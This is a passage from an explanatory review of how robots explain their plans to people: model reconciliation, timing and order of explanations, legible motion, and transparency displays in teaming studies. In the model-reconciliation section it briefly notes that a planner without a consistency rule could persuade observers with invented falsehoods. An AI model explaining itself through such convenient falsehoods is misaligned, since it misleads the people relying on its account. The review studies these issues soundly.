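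A robot standing by a running dishwasher can fully explain its wait by saying that the wash isn't finished, because that wait doesn't depend on a shared plan. But if the robot and a person are each waiting for the other to act, both could stand there for some time, even though they are right about the rack, the cups and the goal. The robot would end the delay by saying, "I'm waiting for you to load the cups."

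Researchers at Arizona State University studied how people cope with a robot that stops. About 60 people searched a collapsed building simulated in the video game Minecraft. They watched through the robot's camera and reported victims and hazards. Sometimes the robot stopped, for example because it was stuck in a doorway or had overheated. The person then had up to a minute to identify the problem before the mission continued.

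One group could ask the robot questions, such as why it had stopped, and an experimenter typed the answers. A second group had a live map and status lights. A third could ask questions and also had the map and lights, while a fourth had no map or lights and could ask only about the robot's location. The fourth group scored lowest on trust in the team and on situation awareness, which is how well they kept track of what was going on. The other three groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Trust in the robot itself did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

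People needed some way to find out what was wrong with the robot, but status lights worked about as well as explanations. The scoring made part of this result almost inevitable, because people earned awareness points for naming the cause of a stop, which both the robot's answers and the lights could reveal. The study is stronger evidence for making a robot's state observable than for explaining a shared plan, since everyone had learned their role before the mission began.

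### A partner who never agreed

Imagine that a guest walks into the kitchen while the robot is carrying cups, and the robot's planner assigns the guest to open the dishwasher. The robot stops in front of the closed door and waits. The robot has its own plan with a part in it for the guest, but this is not a shared plan by the standards of Bratman, Grosz and Kraus, and Levesque and colleagues, because the guest has no intention of loading a dishwasher.

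A robot carrying cups to the dishwasher can ask a guest, "Could you open the door? My hands are full." This tells the guest what the robot needs and leaves them free to refuse. "We're loading the dishwasher and you're opening the door" would give the same information, but it would describe an agreement that doesn't exist. The robot also needs another plan in case the guest refuses, such as putting the cups down. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that in earlier work some people wanted to impose their own preferences, and lost trust in a robot that didn't adapt.

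*Ten challenges* describes the agreement behind joint activity as often tacit, so a guest who sees that the robot's hands are full and reaches for the handle may have agreed to help without saying so. But the guest may be reaching for it only to get a clean glass. A robot that mistook the guest for a partner might then wait for help that never comes.

Even a willing partner may not owe the robot anything. Bratman argues that acting together doesn't in general depend on obligations. His example is a string quartet of Ayn Rand enthusiasts who could play together while insisting that none of them had any obligation to the others. When the robot in the juice-making game told students what they were "supposed" to do, it was reporting its own schedule, so "I was expecting you to get the plate" would have been more accurate.

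### Is the shared plan a separate part?

Bratman constructs shared plans without any special "we-intention" beyond the intentions of individuals, as do Grosz and Kraus. Levesque and colleagues likewise reduce joint intentions to the mental states of the participants. If they are right, a robot could convey a shared plan entirely through beliefs and goals. For example, it could convey that it believes the person will load the cups, wants the rack to be clear by then, and believes the person knows this. The shared plan would then consist of the same kinds of information as the perceived world state and the purpose, but would include information about people.

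Butterfill doubts that such individual plans, however well they connect, are enough for people to act together. In his example, Ayesha and Beatrice are both handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car. Each wants the car to go over a cliff and planned to force the other at gunpoint. Each then loses her gun, notices that the other wants the same thing, and decides to exploit that instead. They seem to meet Bratman's conditions, yet they hardly seem to be acting together. Butterfill accepts that the objection isn't decisive, because someone could insist that they are acting together.

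Two people moving a table through a narrow doorway could each plan their own movements and then adjust them to what they think the other will do. He suggests that each could instead ask how the two of them should move the table, and so form a single plan that covers both. The robot in the juice-making game plans in this second way, at least at first, because it draws up one schedule for both partners and takes its own next step from that. It could still describe the schedule as a set of beliefs about what each partner will do, but that would be roundabout.

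If the robot gave only the beliefs and goals behind its action, the person at the sink often wouldn't hear what they need. The robot would have cleared the rack whether the job took 90 seconds or 50, so the duration fails the but-for test, and an explanation based on that test would leave it out. The duration could pass the test if the question were why the robot, rather than the person, is clearing the rack. A planner that divides the work by speed might have given the robot the job because the person would have taken longer than 90 seconds.

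The shared plan therefore seems separate in practice, even if it consists only of beliefs and goals. To find the right beliefs and goals to convey, a designer has to ask what the partner is about to do as well as what made the robot act. Sometimes both questions have the same answer. For example, the people who built a model aeroplane with Pepper could divide the fetching well once they knew what the robot could see.

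## Choosing what to say from what the observer already believes

Two people can watch the kitchen robot drive to the dishwasher and need different explanations. Someone who shut the dishwasher door after breakfast knows that it is closed, and may only wonder why the robot didn't bring the cups along. Someone who last saw the door open may not know that it is closed, or that the robot needs a free hand to open it. The robot has the same reasons in both cases, but each person has a different mental model, or picture of what the robot knows, wants and can do.

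A robot could compare its own model with the observer's and mention only the differences that make its plan look wrong. Researchers in automated planning call this model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* as an alternative to what they call a soliloquy. In a soliloquy, a planner justifies its plan by its own model, on the assumption that this also helps the listener. They accept that this may be enough for an expert who is debugging the robot and knows how it works internally.

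### The difference between two models

A planning model M describes the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. A plan that would fail in M has infinite cost.

The robot plans with its own model, M_R, and chooses a plan π that is optimal in that model. The observer judges the plan by a different model, M_H. If C(π, M_H) is greater than C*(M_H), the observer can think of a better plan, and the robot needs to explain its choice.

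A correction changes one item in the observer's model to match the robot's. It might add a fact about the starting situation, remove a goal, or add a precondition to an action. An explanation E is a set of corrections, and M_H + E is the observer's model after those corrections.

- E is complete if C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E), so that the robot's plan is optimal in the updated model.
- E is minimally complete if no complete explanation contains fewer corrections.
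- E is monotonic if it is complete and remains so whichever of the remaining differences the observer learns about later.

Chakraborti and colleagues count every correction equally. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) instead look for the explanation that is easiest to communicate, so a designer can penalize a long or awkward correction more than a short one.

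Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't persuade people with a convenient falsehood. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this rule could invent differences that are false according to its own model.

Corrections to the starting situation convey the perceived world state, and corrections to the goal convey the purpose. The shared plan does not clearly fit the definition, because the model describes only one planner's actions. A designer would have to add the person's steps to the model before the robot could correct someone who thinks the robot is supposed to load the cups.

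### Counting actions in the kitchen

Suppose every action costs 1 and the robot can carry all the cups at once. The person expects four actions: go to the table, pick up the cups, go to the dishwasher, and load them. The robot plans six, because it first goes to the dishwasher and opens the door. The person wrongly thinks that the door is open, that the robot could open it with its hands full, and that the half-full rack is empty.

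| What the robot says | Cheapest plan in the person's updated model | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Table, pick up, dishwasher, load | 4 |
| "The door is closed" | Table, pick up, dishwasher, open, load | 5 |
| "I need an empty hand to open the door" | Table, pick up, dishwasher, load | 4 |
| Both | Dishwasher, open, table, pick up, dishwasher, load | 6 |

The robot's plan is the best one only when both corrections are made. Fetching the cups first would now take seven actions, because the robot would have to put them down to open the door and then pick them up again. The robot needn't mention the half-full rack, since the cups still fit and the action counts don't change.

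The but-for test picked out the same two beliefs, but its result doesn't depend on who is listening. Model reconciliation also depends on what the listener already knows, so the person who shut the door would hear only about the empty hand.

To find the smallest explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues' program starts from the observer's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The search is slow because the program solves a planning problem at every step. On four simulated problems about stacking blocks, it took between 2 and 19 seconds when the observer's model differed from the robot's in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

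A faster version replaces the optimality check with simpler tests. It accepts an explanation if the robot's plan works in the updated model, the plan the observer expected no longer does, and every action in the robot's plan contributes to a later step or the goal. In the kitchen example, this version would stop at "the door is closed", because that rules out the four-action plan. The person would then very likely ask why the robot didn't bring the cups with it.

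How much a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the task. In the block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, the robot had to mention four or all five.

### Corrections that hold up later

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the observer learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Its operator knows none of this and wonders why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room.

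"I have to tuck my arm before I drive" is a minimally complete explanation, but the robot's plan will look wrong again if the operator later learns that the torso must be down too. An operator who doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso will expect a separate crouching action. The smallest monotonic explanation is that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and that the torso has to be down before the robot drives.

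This explanation leaves out that the arm has to be tucked, so an operator who hears it could think that crouching alone would work just as well. It passes the test because the robot's plan ties with the best alternative, and the definition accepts a tie. A person might still want to know why the robot chose one plan over the other.

Monotonic explanations are also longer and slower to compute than minimally complete ones. On the block-stacking problems, they needed three to five corrections and took 5 to 18 minutes to find, compared with about two minutes at most for minimally complete explanations. Monotonic explanations make more sense for someone who will live with the robot for years than for a guest who will see it once.

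### What people did with such explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a second paper by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, tested the idea on people with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The robot is inside a damaged building, and a human commander outside has a map from before the disaster.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot. Each saw 12 routes, along with the true map and the commander's outdated one, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince the commander that the route was correct and the best available. Twelve students could mark as much as they liked and mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible and mostly marked only the minimal set.

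So people can produce minimal explanations but don't seem to prefer them when they have no reason to be brief. This may be because the maps contained few differences and nobody was short of time. The experiment can't show that people would naturally explain a plan by correcting someone's model, because the instructions told them to mark changes on the map. Most of the students agreed that such corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with the cost of other routes.

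In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. They saw the robot's route and had to say whether it was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation listed all the differences between the maps, the minimal set, or only enough to show that the route was passable.

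People who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly in the great majority of cases. They could have done well by always answering "the best", because that was the right answer after every complete explanation. But people also generally recognised when an explanation showed only that the route was passable, which they could not have done by always giving the same answer.

### Guessing what the observer believes

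The original method assumes that the robot has the observer's model, written in the same planning language as its own. This is reasonable for a rescue team that starts with a shared floor plan, but in a kitchen the robot would have to guess the observer's model.

A robot can allow for some uncertainty about what the observer believes by saying more. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 method that looks for one explanation that works for several possible observer models. For example, a robot that didn't know whether a person had seen a closed door would mention the door in case they hadn't.

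The observer's question also gives something away. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently thinks that the robot can see one. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use such clues in a wheelchair with a robotic arm, so that the robot doesn't need a full model of its user. A language model picks out the object and the action in the question, and then searches the robot's own records in this order:

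1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all? It has no entry for a pineapple, for instance.
2. Can it in fact do what the person asked about? If so, it tells them.
3. Has it located the object in the current scene?
4. Is a precondition missing? If it isn't, the software assumes that nobody has trained the robot to do the action.

Besch and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 24 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct every time when the robot hadn't located the object, and 79 per cent of the time when a precondition was missing. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its Ikea product name, and the language model sometimes took the name to mean an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the 79 per cent to 92. A model that saw only the camera image,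 without the robot's records, did considerably worse. No study has yet tested the explanations with users.

The person can also correct the robot. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is actually closed, and the robot updates its record. The formal definition doesn't include this kind of correction. It measures success by how well the observer's model fits the robot's plan, so if a reflection has misled the robot about the dishwasher door, a complete explanation would replace the person's true belief with the robot's false one. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that people might want to negotiate over the robot's model, but their algorithms only change the observer's.

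Another way to avoid the guesswork is to let people propose the alternative themselves. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into an extra constraint on the planner. If someone asked the kitchen robot "Why not go to the table first?", it would look for the best plan that starts at the table. That plan takes seven actions, and someone who sees the robot put the cups down halfway through can work out why. This method works without a model of the person, but only if the person knows what to ask.

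### People who do not look for the best plan

Model reconciliation also assumes that the observer plans as well as the robot does. The rescue game gives reason to doubt this. When the robot's route was not the best one on the commanders' own map, they should have wanted an explanation, but about 40 per cent of the time they didn't ask for one. When the route was the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time.

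Chakraborti and colleagues think players made the unnecessary requests because the game rewarded caution, and failed to make necessary ones mostly because of the limits of people's reasoning. Some players may also have assumed the robot knew the building better than they did, since they had been told their map might be wrong.

A person in a kitchen is even less likely to count actions. They expect the robot to go to the table because the table is closer. An explanation could therefore rule out only the plan the person has in mind. Some of the students who played the robot did this by arguing against particular routes that the commander might expect. But people think of new alternatives. Someone who hears "The door is closed" drops the four-action plan and immediately thinks of the five-action one. A complete explanation rules out both, so it still seems a sensible target even for listeners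 who would never have checked whether the robot's plan was optimal.

A complete explanation may not be enough for listeners who plan badly. They could accept both facts about the door and still not see that the robot has to go there first, so the robot would have to say this explicitly. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a task can have several minimal explanations, and people value them differently although they are equivalent in theory. The number of corrections in an explanation is therefore not a reliable guide to its value.

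### Several corrections at once

A list of corrections can be hard to take in, especially for someone who is busy. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, split the explanation into parts and give each part just before the action that needs it. They wrote three versions:

- In the first, the corrections given so far must make every action up to that point match the plan the person would expect.
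- In the second, only the next actions have to match, on the assumption that busy people don't look back.
- The third works like the first, but the actions may match any of several equally good plans.

Zakershahrak and colleagues showed people a simulated Mars rover carrying out 30 actions, two of them random, and asked which were questionable. The participants' introduction to the task deliberately left out some facts, such as that the rover has limited storage and must calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants also had to solve spatial puzzles, which kept them busy.

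| How people received the corrections | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned (2 were random) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the relevant action (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split at random and spread over the run | 75% | 8.8 |

The differences between the three online versions and the other two methods were statistically significant, and people also found the online explanations less demanding. The random split did worse than giving everything at the start, so smaller portions alone don't explain the benefit, and the parts have to arrive when they are relevant. The analysis covered only 94 of the 150 participants because it excluded anyone who missed the random actions, so the results apply to fairly attentive viewers.

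Online explanation wouldn't help with the trip to the dishwasher, because the robot's first move is the surprising one, and it makes sense only once the person knows both that the door is closed and that the robot needs an empty hand. The method is more useful when surprises come one after another. If the robot later had to rinse the cups because the dishwasher's filter was blocked, it could wait until then to mention the filter.

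When a robot has to give several corrections before it acts, their order can matter. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) imagine a woman who suggests a trip to the shops. Her friend encourages the plan by telling her that the car is ready and then that the rain will soon stop, and only afterwards tells her that the shops are closed for a holiday.

To learn the order in which people prefer to report hazards, researchers asked volunteers to guide somebody out of a damaged building by reporting one hazard at a time. An algorithm then looked for features that could explain the volunteers' orderings. One of the strongest was how much each new fact changed the listener's plan. On new scenarios in the same building, the algorithm predicted 23 of 27 responses.

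They then had other people play the person trapped in a maze. When the hazards came in the learned order, 26 of 27 people found the right route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the order followed distance from the starting point. The difference between one mistake in 27 and seven in 48 could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also dropped slow and careless responses, which left 87 of 163 people in very uneven groups. There is better evidence that the learned order reduced effort, because people reported a significantly lower workload with it.

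### When to speak

A robot that explained every difference between its plan and people's expectations would soon become tiresome. In the kitchen survey, Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate their surprise at each action from 1 to 5 and to say whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30, which would raise an even chance to about 77 per cent.

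The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.93 to 5.62. It is probably too narrow, since the 120 answers came from only 33 people and one person's answers tend to be similar. But even the lower end is a substantial effect.

The robot can't see how surprised someone is, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a record of what the person expects. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions the person expects to follow a. If the next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every pair of consecutive actions once. A designer can prevent this by filling in obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep separate sets for each person in the household.

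This takes far less computation than planning in the observer's model, but it doesn't account for the reasons for an action. Suppose the robot explains one evening that it is going to the dishwasher first because the door is closed. The next evening, the door is open but the rack is full of clean plates. The robot goes to the dishwasher first again and stays silent because the move is already in its record. The person can see the open door and would understandably be puzzled. A robot that compared the two models would notice that the person didn't know about the plates.

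### What needs no words

Observers can correct some of their mistaken beliefs by watching the robot act. Once the robot has opened the dishwasher, for example, anyone watching knows that the door was closed. Some of the students who explained routes after the event left out facts that the commander could infer from the robot's success. Sreedharan and colleagues' planner treats spoken explanations as actions with a cost and allows ordinary actions to inform the observer too. It can also choose a plan that the observer already expects.

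In the kitchen, the robot could carry the cups to the dishwasher, put them down, open the door and pick them up again. This takes seven actions instead of six, but nobody would wonder about the first three, and by the fourth the person could see that the door was closed. The extra action may be better than two short sentences of explanation if the person is too busy to listen, for example because they are on the phone.

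The shape of a robot's movement can also convey its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, which people easily confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. The paper compares the distinction to handwriting. People take trouble to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

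Suppose the robot reaches for a cup with a glass standing next to it. The predictable movement goes straight to the cup, and for much of the way it could just as well be heading for the glass. The legible one swings out on the side away from the glass. Dragan and Srinivasa model what the observer infers with Bayes' rule:

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) · P(G)

Here G is a possible goal, ξ is the part of the movement seen so far, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer expects efficient movements, so the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost.

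This rough calculation uses distance as the cost and counts only the shortest path to each object. The cup and the glass start equally far from the gripper and are equally likely to be its target. Partway along the straight path to the cup, the gripper is 5 units from the cup and 5.5 from the glass, so the odds in favour of the cup are e^0.5 to 1, or a probability of 62 per cent. If the gripper swings out and is 5.5 units from the cup and 7.5 from the glass, the odds are e^2 to 1, or a probability of 88 per cent.

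The detour's length doesn't affect these odds, because it is equally wasteful for both goals. A robot that maximised legibility alone could therefore exaggerate its movements more and more. Dragan and Srinivasa limit how unpredictable the movement may become, and *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports tests of this limit with novice users. Movements within the limit were significantly more legible, but people found those beyond it confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

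Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that legible motion also led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and that motion planned without considering the observer could harm coordination. But a movement can only show which goal the robot has chosen. The kitchen robot could reach for the handle early to show that it is about to open the door, but no arm movement would show that it can't open the door while holding cups.

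### Which steps to mention first

Robots that describe their plans in words usually list the actions in order. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) presents a program that starts instead with the most informative actions. The program keeps a probability for each goal and plan that the listener might attribute to the robot, and picks the actions whose mention would most increase the probability of the true ones. These tend to be actions that the robot's plan shares with few of the others.

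A guest in the kitchen might think the robot is equally likely to load the cups, mop the floor or feed the cat. If the robot says "I'll drive across the kitchen", the guest learns nothing about its goal, because all three tasks fit. "I'll pick up the cups" fits only the first task, so it raises the probability of the true goal from a third to one, a gain of about 1.6 bits. The person who gave the order already knows the goal and gains no information about it, which is consistent with the low rating of the high-level goal in the kitchen survey.

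Persiani and Hellström tried this with ten people and a simulated warehouse robot that had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. People read the robot's plan one sentence at a time and after each sentence chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the most informative actions came first, they chose the correct goal 85 per cent of the time after reading 20 per cent of the plan, or about two sentences. To do as well, they needed about half of the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in the usual order.

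The comparison somewhat favors the informative version, which typically began with the objects the robot would collect, and these make up most of the goal. The usual version began with sentences such as "I will navigate to the central corridor." The experiment therefore mainly shows that people learn a robot's goal faster if it tells them the goal first. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only ten participants. Even so, the result is evidence against the most common way of describing a plan.

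## Predictions, uncertainty and limits

Someone may know exactly why the kitchen robot went to the dishwasher first and still wonder whether it can handle wine glasses, what it will do if the door sticks, and whether it will finish before the guests arrive. The robot's perceived world state and purpose don't answer these questions. A shared plan might include the finishing time, but only for someone whose own steps depend on it. If people often ask such questions, or badly need the answers, an explanation that contains only these three parts leaves out something important.

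### What people want to ask

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people online. The participants watched short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding clothes or making waffles, and read lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down what they would want the robot to explain about the scene and, in answer to a second prompt, what else such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question. Wachowiak and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 categories:

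| What the question was about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | What temperature it cooked the food at |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | Whether it could do the job faster |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Whether the food is safe to eat |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | Why it bumped into the bed |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | Whether any food has expired |
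| Time | 6.5% | How long the tidying took |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | How it tells clean dishes from dirty ones |
| Its understanding, opinions or feelings | 6.2% | Whether it enjoyed the task |
| Possible trouble | 6.1% | What happens if it drops a piece of clothing |
| How it made a decision | 5.4% | How it picked the items for a lunchbox |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | Whether it will dry the dishes |
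| Technical details | 2.7% | Whether it needs charging |

Some of these categories fit the three parts well. A robot that reports its perceived world state can answer questions about the home, and also about how it knew something if it can trace the belief to its source. Its beliefs and purpose together answer most why-questions, and a shared plan answers some questions about time and next steps. But the three parts leave questions about abilities, how well the task went and possible trouble mostly unanswered, and these make up 29 per cent of the total. The largest category also fits poorly, because a robot could explain every choice it made without mentioning the oven temperature.

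People gave the highest average importance rating, 4.01, to questions about what the robot would do in a hypothetical difficulty or how it makes sure it does a task correctly. Questions about how the robot knew something also rated highly, at about 3.95. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, just ahead of questions about the robot's understanding, opinions or feelings at 3.53.

This result challenges the field's focus on why-questions less than it first appears to. Why-questions still scored well above the middle of the scale. The gap of 0.43 between them and questions about trouble is smaller than the variation in how generously people rated (a standard deviation of 0.58). People also rated only the questions they had written themselves, so the importance ratings for why-questions exclude anyone who didn't think to ask one.

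The choice of scenes may matter more. The videos came from robot companies and research groups, and mostly showed chores going well. Only a few of the written lists included a failure, such as a broken plate. In the kitchen survey, people wanted explanations much more often when an action surprised them, and little in these scenes was surprising. The second prompt was for questions beyond the scene, which probably also led people to ask about other abilities and hypothetical problems. Someone whose robot has just done something unexpected, such as driving past the cups, might well ask why before asking anything else.

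The counts also depend on how people find out what a robot did. Details of the task made up 36 per cent of the questions about the written lists but only 16 per cent of those about the videos, where people could see the details for themselves. The humans in the videos mostly watched the robot or took an object from it, so the dataset provides little evidence of what teammates ask. Participants also saw each robot do a task only once, whereas someone who has lived with a robot for a year will no longer ask whether it can fold shirts. One researcher sorted the questions, though a second person independently sorted 96 of them and agreed on 79 per cent of those. Most importantly, the study recorded what people ask but did not test whether the answers would help them.

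The 76 people who rated their experience with robots as low asked more about plain facts. Details of the task made up 23.3 per cent of their questions, against 15.7 per cent for the 24 more experienced people, and the state of the home made up 9.8 per cent against 3.1 per cent. The more experienced people asked more about possible problems, how the robot made its decisions and what it could do. Wachowiak and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences, and the smaller group was experienced only in a relative sense, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. Still, people who have seen robots fail would know to ask about failure, and novices might need to be told about it unprompted.

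People are especially unlikely to ask about limits. Of the 245 questions about abilities, 129 were about whether the robot could do some further task and only 17 were about what it could not do. The people who built a model aeroplane with Pepper were nearly as confident about what it could see when they had to guess as when a headset showed them. People therefore can't be relied on to notice where a robot's abilities end, so the robot has to state its limits without being asked. It also needs an accurate record of its abilities, because a language model without one may make up an answer.

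### A model with room for forecasts

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have worked on this wider set of needs, mostly with robots and planning software for soldiers. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed three levels of information that a machine should make available to the person overseeing it. They adapted the levels from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

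| Level | What the machine conveys | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "I'm going to the dishwasher to open it." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The door is closed, and I can't open it while holding cups." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, how likely they are, and any uncertainty | "The cups will be in by ten past six, unless the door sticks again." |

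Purpose belongs to level 1, and the beliefs that affected the robot's choice belong to level 2. Displays based on the model may also show what the robot perceives in general at level 1, so the perceived world state can fall under both levels. The shared plan covers part of level 3, such as when the rack will be clear. None of these covers the rest of level 3, including the chance that the robot will drop a glass. The original model has no obvious place for who does which step.

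*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to teams. In the new version, the machine also conveys its understanding of the person's tasks and their joint tasks, which is some of what teammates need to coordinate. The person can correct the machine or add information at every level. For instance, if a planner lists three constraints it considered, an operator who knows that one no longer matters can tell it to ignore that constraint. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed this extension after reviewing their experiments and left testing it to later studies.

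In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't think a machine always has to provide every level of information. They suggest that a person under time pressure might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because people who understand an unreliable machine better should trust it less. They want people to accept the machine's good suggestions and reject its bad ones.

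### What happens when a display shows more

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, tried the levels on a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Sixty people watched a virtual environment for threats while they kept track of the robot through its display. Each of them used four versions:

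- The basic version showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal.
- The version with reasons added the main motive for its current action, such as saving time.
- The version with predictions also showed when the robot expected to arrive and what resources it would use.
- The version with uncertainty also marked how unsure the robot was of its information.

People predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's predictions. They also understood its reasoning better than when the display gave only the basic information and the reasons, perhaps because it is easier to see why a robot is saving fuel if one knows it predicts that it will run low. Trust was also highest with the predictions, and workload did not differ between versions of the display.

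Adding uncertainty to the display, as a halo around the icons for things the robot had perceived, brought no further gain. But people only had to keep track of the robot, not make decisions for it, so the experiment can't show whether seeing uncertainty helps people make decisions.

In the convoy studies, people did have to decide. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided three vehicles through a simulated town while a software planner suggested route changes. They also had to watch for enemies and read messages from a commander. Six of the planner's 18 suggestions were wrong, and the commander's messages contained the information needed to reject them. Wright and colleagues counted each wrong suggestion a person accepted as a sign of complacency, meaning the person was leaving too much to the machine.

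| What the planner's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The suggestion alone | 3.25 |
| The suggestion and a reason, such as dense fog ahead | 1.14 |
| The suggestion, the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour | 2.65 |

Giving the reason cut mistakes by almost two thirds, and adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. The reason probably helped because it showed people what to check. Someone who reads about dense fog ahead can compare this with what the commander has just reported. The age of the information is relevant too, but it is hard to use without knowing how long fog usually lasts. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) also analysed eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, and concluded that the people who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed than complacent.

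This complicates the advice that a robot with an old sensor reading should say "the door was closed when I last looked". A person standing in the kitchen can look at the door, but someone busy in another room might be better served by "I'll check the door first", which leaves them nothing to work out.

In a second convoy experiment, people also had information about hazards on the suggested route, and giving them the planner's reason made little difference, apparently because they could compare the two routes themselves. The first experiment also supports the warning about trust. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people reported the least trust in the planner when they had the reason alone, and they also used it best in that condition. Lower trust was an improvement because the planner was wrong a third of the time.

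In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people choose between two plans that a software agent recommended for each mission of a group of unmanned vehicles. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. People were best at accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones when the display covered all three levels of information, including uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide.

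Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated this study with slight changes and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people again made the best decisions when shown all the information, including uncertainty, but this time the extra information slowed them down significantly.

None of the three programmes tested predictions without reasons. In the squad and vehicle studies, each more detailed display included everything in the previous one, and the convoy studies varied only the reasons. The studies therefore don't show whether an observer in a hurry needs only the action and its likely outcome. All of the experiments used simulations, and largely the same group of researchers proposed the model and ran the tests.

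### When uncertainty is worth mentioning

Uncertainty helped people who had to choose a plan, but not people who were only keeping track of a robot. One possible explanation is that it is useful only when it could change what someone does. Suppose the kitchen robot is about to load a glass bowl and puts the probability that the bowl is dishwasher-safe at p. A person could check the label, which costs a little effort, c. If they don't check and the bowl breaks, they lose its value, L. Checking is worthwhile when

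(1 − p) · L > c

If the bowl is worth £30 and the person would pay 50p to avoid the effort of checking, they should check whenever the robot is less than about 98.3 per cent sure that the bowl is safe to load. A robot that is 90 per cent sure should ask them to check, while one that is 99.9 per cent sure can load the bowl. If nobody is at home to check, the robot should leave the bowl on the counter.

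Observers can use the age of a fog report in this calculation only if they can turn it into a probability. The planner could do this for them by reporting that "the fog has probably lifted", if it had enough information about fog to support that statement. The calculation also assumes that the robot's estimates are accurate. A robot that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right half the time would do more harm than one that gives no figure.

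### Naming what the robot has not learned

A robot can also state its uncertainty while someone is still teaching it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry a mug of coffee across a table from people who guide its arm. Suppose they pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't mind how close it gets, or whether they were concentrating on keeping the mug upright. In their model, the probability that someone demonstrates a path τ is

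P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't learn from them how much the laptop matters.

Merker and colleagues' method has four steps:

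1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
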